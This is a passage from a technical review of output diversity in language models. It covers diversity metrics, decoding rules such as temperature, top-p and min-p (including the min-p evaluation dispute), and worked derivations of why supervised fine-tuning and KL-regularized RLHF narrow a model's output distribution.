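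Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In pilot experiments, raters gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, and they struggled with sets of more than 10 responses. Asking them to rate the similarity of each pair cost three times as much as asking about the whole set, and the averaged ratings followed temperature less closely.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 diversity scores, mostly on sets of four sentences that had to include certain words. They compared the scores with GPT-4o's ratings, so they checked them against human judgment only indirectly. Five trained annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 80.6% of 70 pairs of sets, and their agreement with each other was moderate. On sentences by GPT-4 Turbo, self-BLEU matched GPT-4o's choice of the more diverse set 48% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 64% for distinct 4-grams, 77% for mean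 embedding distance, and 81% for the best embedding-based version of the Vendi Score.

Much of self-BLEU's failure came from deliberately bad text, such as sentences with shuffled words. It agreed with GPT-4o 73% of the time on well-formed sentences but only 28% of the time on the bad ones. GPT-4o was instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, so the 28% measures agreement under that rule. People didn't check this result, because all 70 pairs they checked were well-formed. On another task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, self-BLEU did as well as the embedding-based scores, at about 77%.

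Embedding distance thus has better support than n-gram scores as a measure of content. Most of that support comes from tests on single sentences, whereas the stories in the Olmo 3 comparison averaged about 700 words. NLI diversity has less support. Kirk and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant as having shown that distinct n-grams, embedding similarity and NLI diversity all align well with human judgement, but Tevet and Berant ran their tests before NLI diversity and EAD were introduced in 2022.

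### Nonsense, sample size, length and the encoder

Incoherent text can raise any of these scores. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled all the words in each sentence, 1 minus self-BLEU rose from 0.80 to 0.97, while embedding distance hardly changed (0.27 to 0.28). But grammatical sentences that made no sense raised embedding distance to 0.42. Incoherence can therefore distort comparisons with base models, which often write worse than fine-tuned ones. GPT-4.1 mini picked the stories by Olmo 3 Think over the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so some of the base model's distance of 0.54 may come from stories that become incoherent.

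The number of different answers depends on how many responses are sampled, even after dividing by that number. If a model picks evenly from ten answers, four responses will contain 3.4 different answers on average (86% of the number sampled), and sixteen will contain 8.1 (51%). Shypula and colleagues had this problem when they looked only at working programs, because some models produced many more of those than others, so they switched to an average over pairs, which doesn't have this problem. The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of responses, so a score from 16 responses isn't comparable with one from 100.

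Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether response length could explain their embedding results. Answers to the grade-school mathematics problems and to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, had nearly the same average length (137 and 142 words) but very different mean distances (0.13 and 0.26). They conclude that length doesn't systematically predict diversity. Because this comparison is between tasks, with all models averaged together, it doesn't rule out an effect of length when one model writes longer answers than another to the same prompts.

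The choice of encoder can change the size of a result. Tevet and Berant found that, on the prompt-completion task, Sentence-BERT scores had a correlation of 0.68 with content diversity, compared with 0.40 for BERTScore, which also compares texts with a neural network. Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of correct solutions to short Python problems in three ways. From the base model to Olmo 3 Think, mean distance fell by 67% with a general-purpose text encoder, by 58% with an encoder made for code, and by 36% when they compared the programs' syntax trees directly, without an encoder.

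## How decoding rules reshape the model's probabilities

Each decoding rule rests on an assumption about which tokens are good, and two small examples make these assumptions easy to compare. The first is the four-city model, which gives Valparaíso a probability of 0.6, Nairobi 0.25, Osaka 0.1 and Quito 0.05. The second is a step at which ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1.

### Searching for the most likely text

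Greedy decoding always returns Valparaíso, and among ten equal tokens it always returns the same one, usually whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely response. Suppose a model starts a city name with "New" (0.6) or "San" (0.4). The next token after "New" is "York" (0.5), "Delhi" (0.3) or "Orleans" (0.2), and the next token after "San" is "Francisco" (0.9) or "Diego" (0.1). Greedy decoding returns "New York", which has a probability of 0.30, although "San Francisco" has a probability of 0.36.

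Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial responses at once. With a beam of size $b$, it extends each of the $b$ partial responses by every possible token, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the $b$ most probable results. A beam of 2 keeps both "New" and "San" after the first step, so it finds San Francisco. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes searching for the most probable text as desirable in translation and question answering, where the input heavily constrains the output.

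Beam search works badly in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an early base model, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With a beam of 32, the continuation came to repeat the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over. With a beam of 64 or more, the search ended the text immediately.

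One cause of repetitive text is a feedback loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. Decoding methods that search for high-probability text therefore tend to end up repeating the same phrase.

Even without loops, the most likely text would be strange. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most likely single sequence is all heads, which is about 160 times as likely as any particular sequence with 14 heads. But there are 38,760 sequences with 14 heads, so 14 heads comes up 19% of the time, compared with 0.08% for all heads. Human writing is more like the mixed sequences. People mostly use fairly predictable words and occasionally a surprising one, and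 text with no surprises is very rare.

Sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities avoids the loops, but GPT-2's text then drifted into nonsense. One version of the unicorn story was about cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros, who say "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get too much probability. If the tail has 1% of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of including at least one token from it. That token then becomes part of the context, which makes it hard for the model to return to coherent text.

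Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. In a comparison of decoding rules on 5,000 passages, beam search produced text with a lower perplexity than human text, and unaltered sampling produced text with a higher one. Most later rules are designed to produce text with a perplexity between those of beam search and unaltered sampling.

### Temperature

Temperature divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

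$$p_i' = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature 1, Valparaíso is 12 times as likely as Quito. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares this ratio to 144, and the four probabilities become about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. Raising it to 2 reduces the ratio to the square root of 12, about 3.5, and the probabilities become 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. If ten tokens are equally likely, they remain so at any temperature.

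Temperature changes the relative sizes of the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. It never removes a token, so a high temperature can give too much probability to the many unlikely tokens in the tail. Suppose the four cities share 99% of the probability, in the same proportions as before, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the other 1% equally. At temperature 2, the nonsense tokens would together have 85% of the probability, even though each would still be far less likely than Quito.

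### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation removes unlikely tokens in the tail of the distribution, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again.

Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. With $k=2$, it keeps Valparaíso and Nairobi and rescales their probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29. In the example with ten equally likely tokens, it also keeps only two. Holtzman and colleagues objected to keeping the same number of tokens at every step, because some steps have hundreds of reasonable options while others have only one or two. A small $k$ makes the text bland when there are many good options, and a large $k$ lets in bad tokens when there are few. Rescaling then raises the probabilities of those bad tokens.

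They proposed top-p, or nucleus sampling, instead. It keeps the smallest set $S$ of most likely tokens for which

$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i \ge p$$

With $p = 0.9$, the rule keeps three cities, because the first two total only 0.85, and it keeps nine of the ten equal tokens. The number of tokens kept now varies from step to step, but the rule still removes roughly the same share of the probability every time, regardless of how much of it is on bad tokens. With the ten equal tokens, it drops one that is as good as the other nine. If a model gives 0.85 to the only correct token and spreads the rest over wrong ones, top-p at 0.9 keeps some of the wrong tokens to reach 0.9.

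Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, compares each token with the most likely one. It keeps token $i$ if

$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.2$, the cutoff for the cities is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so Valparaíso and Nairobi remain. For the ten equal tokens the cutoff is only 0.02, so all ten remain. The assumption is that a token is good if its probability isn't too far below the best token's. This can exclude too much when the model is confident. Nguyen and colleagues describe a step where the top five tokens have 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three of them, but min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first and discards the other 20% of the probability. If the second token began another acceptable answer, the model can no longer produce it.

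Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical argument for cutoffs of this general kind in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. For example, if a model never overstates a probability by more than 0.001, any token to which it gives more than 0.001 must be possible. The guarantee does not cover good tokens below the threshold, and no cutoff can separate good tokens from bad ones where the two alternate down the ranking, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues found they often do.

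### Locally typical sampling

Locally typical sampling doesn't always keep the most likely token. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that people choose words whose information content, or surprise, is close to what a reader would expect at that point. The expected surprise is the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution, so the rule ranks tokens by their distance from it:

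$$d_i = \big|-\ln p_i - H\big|$$

It then keeps the closest tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total (*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, 2024). *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) describes a variant that keeps every token within a fixed distance of $H$.

The entropy of the four cities is 1.03 nats. Nairobi's surprise is 1.39 and Valparaíso's is 0.51, so Nairobi is closer to the entropy and ranks first. With a total of 0.9, the rule keeps the same three cities as top-p. With a total of 0.2, which the paper used for one of its sample stories, it keeps only Nairobi and returns it every time. The ten equally likely tokens all have a surprise equal to the entropy, so the rule has to break the tie arbitrarily.

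In tests on two tasks, people rated text from this rule as comparable to or better than text from other sampling rules. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (2023) questions the rule's use of expected surprise as a reference point, because that value comes from the model's unaltered distribution, and text sampled from that distribution is relatively poor in quality.

| Rule | Valparaíso | Nairobi | Osaka | Quito | Effective number | Kept out of ten equal tokens |
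|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Min-p, $p_{\text{base}}=0.2$ | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 10 |
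| Locally typical, total 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### The order of temperature and truncation

People often combine temperature with truncation. The order makes no difference for top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking, but it can affect the result for top-p. Applying top-p at 0.9 and then temperature 2 removes Quito and leaves the other three cities at 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If temperature comes first, the three most likely cities have a combined probability of only 0.88, so top-p keeps Quito, with a probability of 0.12.

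The effect on min-p is easy to work out exactly. After temperature, token $i$ survives if $p_i^{1/\tau} \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}^{1/\tau}$. Raising both sides to the power $\tau$ gives

$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}}^{\,\tau} \times p_{\max}$$

So min-p at 0.2 after temperature 2 keeps all four cities, just as min-p at 0.04 does on the original probabilities. Min-p at 0.1 after temperature 3 is equivalent to 0.001 on the original probabilities. Temperature 0.5 raises the equivalent threshold instead, and min-p at 0.2 then keeps only Valparaíso.

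Top-p is less effective at removing unlikely tokens when the temperature is high. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model completes a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The probability of "light" is 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Applying top-p at 0.9 afterwards raises it to just 38.2%. Tokens outside the top six then have about 40% of the probability, compared with about 0.1% at temperature 1. Min-p leaves only "light", with 80.9%, and "sunlight", with 19.1%.

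### The dispute over min-p

In a paper selected for oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Some of the largest differences they reported between min-p and top-p were on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With the model Mistral 7B at temperature 1.5, accuracy was 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 1, the figures were 30.9% and 27.7%, and at temperature 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scored 26.3% at temperature 2 and top-p scored 6.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the difference probably shows that the model kept producing usable answers with min-p, rather than that it could still reason.

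To measure diversity, Nguyen and colleagues tried 20 settings of each rule on GSM8K and estimated the entropy of the correct solutions from their embeddings. Min-p generally gave better combinations of accuracy and entropy. They also had Llama 3 70B write three short stories at each setting, and 54 people rated each set from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. At the settings meant to give more variety (min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.9), the diversity scores at temperature 1 were 7.74 for min-p and 7.04 for top-p. At temperature 3, they were 7.66 and 7.49.

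Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the study and found that participants had also rated ordinary sampling without truncation. The version that reviewers saw omitted these ratings, which were a third of the data. At temperature 1, ordinary sampling scored 7.66 for diversity, almost the same as min-p. The original significance test also pooled all the settings, including top-p at 0.1. That setting is close to greedy decoding and never scored above 2.4 for diversity, so it made top-p look much worse overall.

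Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-variety settings, comparing min-p with each alternative at each temperature on each rating. Five tests favoured min-p at the 5% significance level. After a correction for running 12 tests, only one still did, which compared min-p with ordinary sampling on quality at temperature 3. None of the diversity results remained significant.

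So the data don't support a claim that min-p is consistently superior, though it may have a small advantage. It had the highest average in all six combinations of rating and temperature, mostly by a few tenths of a point. Neither analysis can settle whether min-p is better, because every participant read the same three stories for a given setting, and another three from that setting might have scored differently. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

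Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a much larger test on GSM8K, with the base and fine-tuned versions of nine models, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. They compared the best accuracy each rule reached when all rules had the same number of settings to try. In a blog post of the same name, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a second run with the standard format gave nearly identical results, except that min-p did better on two fine-tuned Gemma 2 models.

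This is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best accuracy people can expect on such problems. It is weaker evidence about the original claim, which was mostly about high temperatures, and it doesn't measure diversity.

Nguyen and colleagues responded to the criticism with a second human study. By their account, the software in the first study had applied temperature after truncation, which reduced the differences between the rules. The new software applied temperature first. This time, participants read one complete story per setting, with instructions to penalize incoherence. The table lists the average quality score followed by the average diversity score.

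| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
| 2 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 6.03 / 7.80 |
| 3 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

Min-p tolerates high temperatures better than top-p. Top-p at 0.95 produces gibberish at temperature 2 and top-p at 0.9 does so at temperature 3, while min-p at 0.1 still gives a readable story. It is less clear that anyone benefits from such high temperatures. The best quality score is at temperature 1, and the case for extra diversity depends heavily on a diversity score of 7.80, which Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the public data should be 5.80. If they are right, the highest diversity score is 7.10, for min-p at temperature 2, compared with 6.97 for top-p at 0.9 at the same temperature. That difference is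 too small to be meaningful, since the standard errors are around 0.36.

The second study's diversity scores must describe something within a story, because a person who reads one story per setting can't judge how much a model's stories differ from each other. The scores therefore don't measure per-prompt diversity.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit from min-p at higher temperatures, where overall scores are worse. Nguyen and colleagues accept that quality at those temperatures can be lower than the best quality at low temperatures. Min-p makes high temperatures safer to use, but there is no good evidence that it gives more varied stories than a well-chosen top-p setting at the same quality.

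### Temperature over whole responses

All the sampling rules so far adjust one step at a time, and this has a side effect that is easy to miss. Applying a temperature of 0.5 at every token does not apply a temperature of 0.5 to the distribution of whole responses. The latter would make the probability of each response proportional to $p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$. Ahmed and Singh point out in a footnote that this is the token-level rule with an extra factor. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, it is

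$$p_\tau(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1/\tau} \sum_{y_{>t}} p(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})^{1/\tau}$$

The sum runs over every possible continuation after the token $y_t$. At temperatures below 1, it is large when a few continuations have most of the probability and small when many share it. Ordinary temperature sampling leaves the sum out because it is infeasible to calculate for a long text.

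Applying temperature to each token gives different results from applying it to whole responses, even for two-token city names. A temperature of 0.5 squares the model's probabilities before renormalizing them, so "New" has a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and "San" has 0.4² = 0.16. The squared probabilities of the continuations sum to 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 after "New" and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after "San". Token-level temperature ignores these sums when choosing the first token, and returns New York 46% of the time and San Francisco 30%. Whole-response temperature takes them into account, and returns San Francisco 48% of the time and New York 34%. As the temperature approaches zero, token-level temperature becomes greedy decoding and always returns New York, while whole-response temperature always returns San Francisco, the most likely response.

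A low token-level temperature therefore favours popular openings, even when the probability of each complete response that follows is small.

### A decoder that takes later entropy into account

Ahmed and Singh's own decoder, EPIC, tries to correct for what comes after a token. Their argument is that a model can be very close to the true distribution of text at each step and still produce long texts with the wrong entropy, because small errors can build up. EPIC estimates the entropy $H_k(y_t)$ of the next $k$ tokens that would follow each candidate, and reweights the candidates:

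$$q_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, e^{-\alpha H_k(y_t)}$$

Here $q$ is the model's distribution, and $\alpha$ is the value that makes held-out text, or a larger model's text, most likely under the adjusted distribution. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 nat after the first and 3 nats after the second, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. EPIC then raises the first token's probability to 73% and lowers the second's to 27%. A negative $\alpha$ would raise the second token's probability instead.

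Ahmed and Singh describe this as reducing the probability of both low-entropy repetition and high-entropy gibberish, but for any one value of $\alpha$, the formula makes uncertain continuations either less likely or more likely. It can match the average entropy to that of the reference text.

Estimating the entropy after every token in the vocabulary would be too slow, so EPIC uses upper and lower bounds to rule out most candidates and runs the estimate for only a handful. Ahmed and Singh tested it on creative writing, news summaries and the GSM8K mathematics problems. They report that EPIC's stories and summaries were rated higher by a language model used as a judge than those from widely used decoding rules, and that its output scored higher on automatic measures of diversity. They also reported that it outperformed all the baselines on GSM8K. These comparisons were made by EPIC's developers,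 and the first favourable results for min-p also came from its developers.

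## Why fine-tuning can narrow the output distribution

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities that a decoding rule works with, often narrowing the distribution. Some explanations for this narrowing are proofs about the optimum, the distribution a model would have if training solved its objective perfectly. Others come from observing real training, which stops early and uses a limited number of examples. Trained models can end up far from the optimum, so the proofs may not apply to them.

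### Supervised fine-tuning

Nothing in the SFT loss favours a narrow distribution as such. Let $q$ be the distribution of training responses to a prompt and $p$ the model's distribution. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\ln p(y)] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Training can't change the first term, which is the entropy of the training responses. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when $p = q$, so at the ideal optimum the model is exactly as varied as its training responses. It would name each city as often as the writers of those responses did, whether they named a hundred cities equally often or nearly always named Paris.

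The source of the responses therefore matters, because developers often use other models to write them, and those models may have narrow distributions themselves. Pooling the responses of two models adds at most 1 bit to their average entropy, so it can at most double the effective number. For the Think version of Olmo 3, the SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version's data came from more sources, including three GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think lost more diversity than Instruct at this stage, and they attribute the difference to Think's two teachers. This was not a controlled test, because Instruct's SFT also started from the model that Think's SFT had produced, and its examples left out the reasoning text.

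Many datasets also have only one response per prompt. The training responses to each prompt then have zero entropy, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded response a probability of 1. In the four-city model, if the recorded answer is Nairobi, a single update raises Nairobi's logit in proportion to 0.75, which is 1 minus its current probability. The update lowers the logits of Valparaíso, Osaka and Quito in proportion to their probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The most probable alternative therefore gets the largest reduction, even though it may be just as good an answer.

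When many similar prompts have different recorded answers, the updates from individual examples roughly cancel, and the model's output distribution ends up close to the distribution of those answers. Repeated passes over a small dataset weaken this effect because the model can memorize which response belongs to which prompt. It then learns to put high probability on a single response, and may do the same for new prompts.

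In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) report that the range of responses narrowed after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) across several models and benchmarks. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of the variety it learned in pretraining. To separate the effect of SFT from that of any earlier preference tuning, they included three models that had only been pretrained (versions of OLMo 2, Mistral and Pythia).

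*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It compares a model's outputs with a target dataset and finds that the outputs can be either more or less varied than the target. Depending on the model and the dataset, SFT can raise or lower diversity towards the target. The two results are compatible, because SFT should narrow the base model's output when the training data is less varied than that output, and can widen it when the data is more varied.

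### The optimum of the RLHF objective

To find the distribution that maximizes the RLHF objective for one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward, as in DPO, gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting that into the objective leaves

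$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose three responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The first response's extra 0.1 of reward multiplies its weight by $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to the others. The new probabilities are about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The effective number of responses falls from 2.8 to about 1.6, although the other two responses' rewards are only slightly lower.

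The best response in this example was also the most likely one. If the third response had the reward of 1.0 instead, a $\beta$ of 0.109 would raise it exactly to the level of the first. The probabilities would be 0.38, 0.23 and 0.38, and the effective number would rise slightly, to 2.9. The outcome depends on how the differences in reward compare with the differences in reference probability:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

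*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this formula. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which the paper describes as common, and equal reference probabilities, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Reward models output real numbers, so exact ties are rare, and with such a small $\beta$ nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest score. On this view, a model may lose diversity because training has correctly optimized the objective its developers chose.

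The same effect can make a model almost always give the response that a majority prefers. In RLHF, the share of people who prefer response A to response B is usually modeled as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. If 70% prefer A, its reward is about 0.85 higher than B's. If the two responses were equally likely before fine-tuning, a $\beta$ of 0.05 would make A about 23 million times as likely as B. The model would match the 70–30 split only if $\beta$ were 1.

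*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes instead from the same optimum that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because an exponential is never zero and so every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. But a nonzero probability is very weak protection against collapse. With $\beta = 0.01$, the model in the first example would return something other than its most likely response about once in 22,000 draws.

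### What happens when rewards are equal

If several responses have the same reward, the exponentials cancel, and their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model for any $\beta$ above zero. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, all correct answers typically earn the same reward, so training to the optimum makes wrong answers less likely without narrowing the choice among correct ones. If a trained model does narrow that choice, the cause must be something other than the optimum.

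Equal rewards don't close the gap between common and rare answers either. If the reference model produces one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, and lowering $\beta$ doesn't change that. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second way the objective specifies a target with only one mode. They are right about the target, but "designed" in their title is too strong for this case because the reference model already favored one answer.

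Training can end far from the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. All but one of the runs with this reward ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of ones to twos, so a run that ended up giving only 2 can't have reached it. With a modified reward designed to give both answers equal probability, many runs kept producing both.

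Training can favour one of two correct answers even when both earn the same reward, as a small calculation shows. The model in this calculation has one adjustable score per answer and starts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 for two correct answers and 0.6 for a wrong one. Without a KL penalty, following the gradient of the average reward raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more likely answer gains faster. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 3 to 1 at the start to about 8 to 1 when the model is right 90% of the time, and about 24 to 1 at 99%.

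*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. Some developers now leave the penalty out, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think.

### Whether reverse KL is to blame

The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence because it averages over responses from the model being trained. A forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over responses from the reference model. Researchers often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the usual diagnosis that reverse KL causes mode collapse because it is mode-seeking.

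Minimizing reverse KL divergence can make a model ignore parts of its target when the model is too simple to match all of it. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact example. Suppose the target is a mixture of separate components with weights $w_i$, and the model can copy only one of them. The reverse KL divergence from copying component $i$ is $-\ln w_i$. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that is 0.51 for the first component and 0.92 for the second, so the model copies the first and ignores the second.

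A model that can represent the whole mixture does not have to favour some modes over others, because the divergence is zero when the model matches the mixture exactly. Language models are this flexible, at least for any single prompt. In small simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, a restricted model showed the familiar behaviour, while a flexible one recovered all the modes with either divergence.

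They also worked out the optimum when the penalty is a forward KL divergence. It belongs to a different family of distributions:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the three responses from before gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Optimum with reverse KL | Effective number | Optimum with forward KL | Effective number |
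|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 2.7 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.08 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.2 |

A forward KL penalty also concentrates probability, though less sharply than reverse KL. The size of $\beta$ affects this concentration much more than the direction of the penalty does. Like reverse KL, forward KL preserves the reference model's probability ratios between outputs with equal rewards.

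At the optimum, then, the narrowing comes from differences in reward that are large relative to $\beta$, not from the reverse KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the variety of the reference model. The revised abstract for ICLR 2026 is more cautious on this point than the 2025 version, and describes the regularizer's role as "more nuanced" than a general tendency to seek or cover modes.

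The direction of the KL divergence could still matter during training. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples, so it can't bring back a response that has become too rare to be sampled. Minimizing the forward KL divergence from the ideal target would avoid this, but it would require a sum over all possible answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives the example of finding a route through 20 cities, which has about $10^{18}$ possible tours. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also criticize the mode-seeking penalty and argue that a better choice of divergence helps keep reasoning models diverse. This is consistent with the analysis of the optimum, because a different penalty may help a model whose training stops well short of it.

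### Raters' taste for familiar text

When many responses are equally good, a slight bias in the reward can decide which of them wins. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have such a bias because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call it typicality bias, and use a response's log-probability under a base model as a measure of how typical it is:

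$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is the real quality of the response, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Substituting this reward into the RLHF optimum turns $e^{\alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta}$ into $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

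$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among responses of equal true quality, the optimum is the reference distribution raised to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature on whole responses, rather than on each token, with $\gamma$ in place of $1/\tau$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the effective number of responses falls from 2.8 to 2.3. But training builds this change into the weights, so developers can't switch it off as they can a sampling setting.

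To look for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses, with the same prompt and the same correctness rating within each pair, and found that the response with the higher log-probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with an uncertainty of 0.07.

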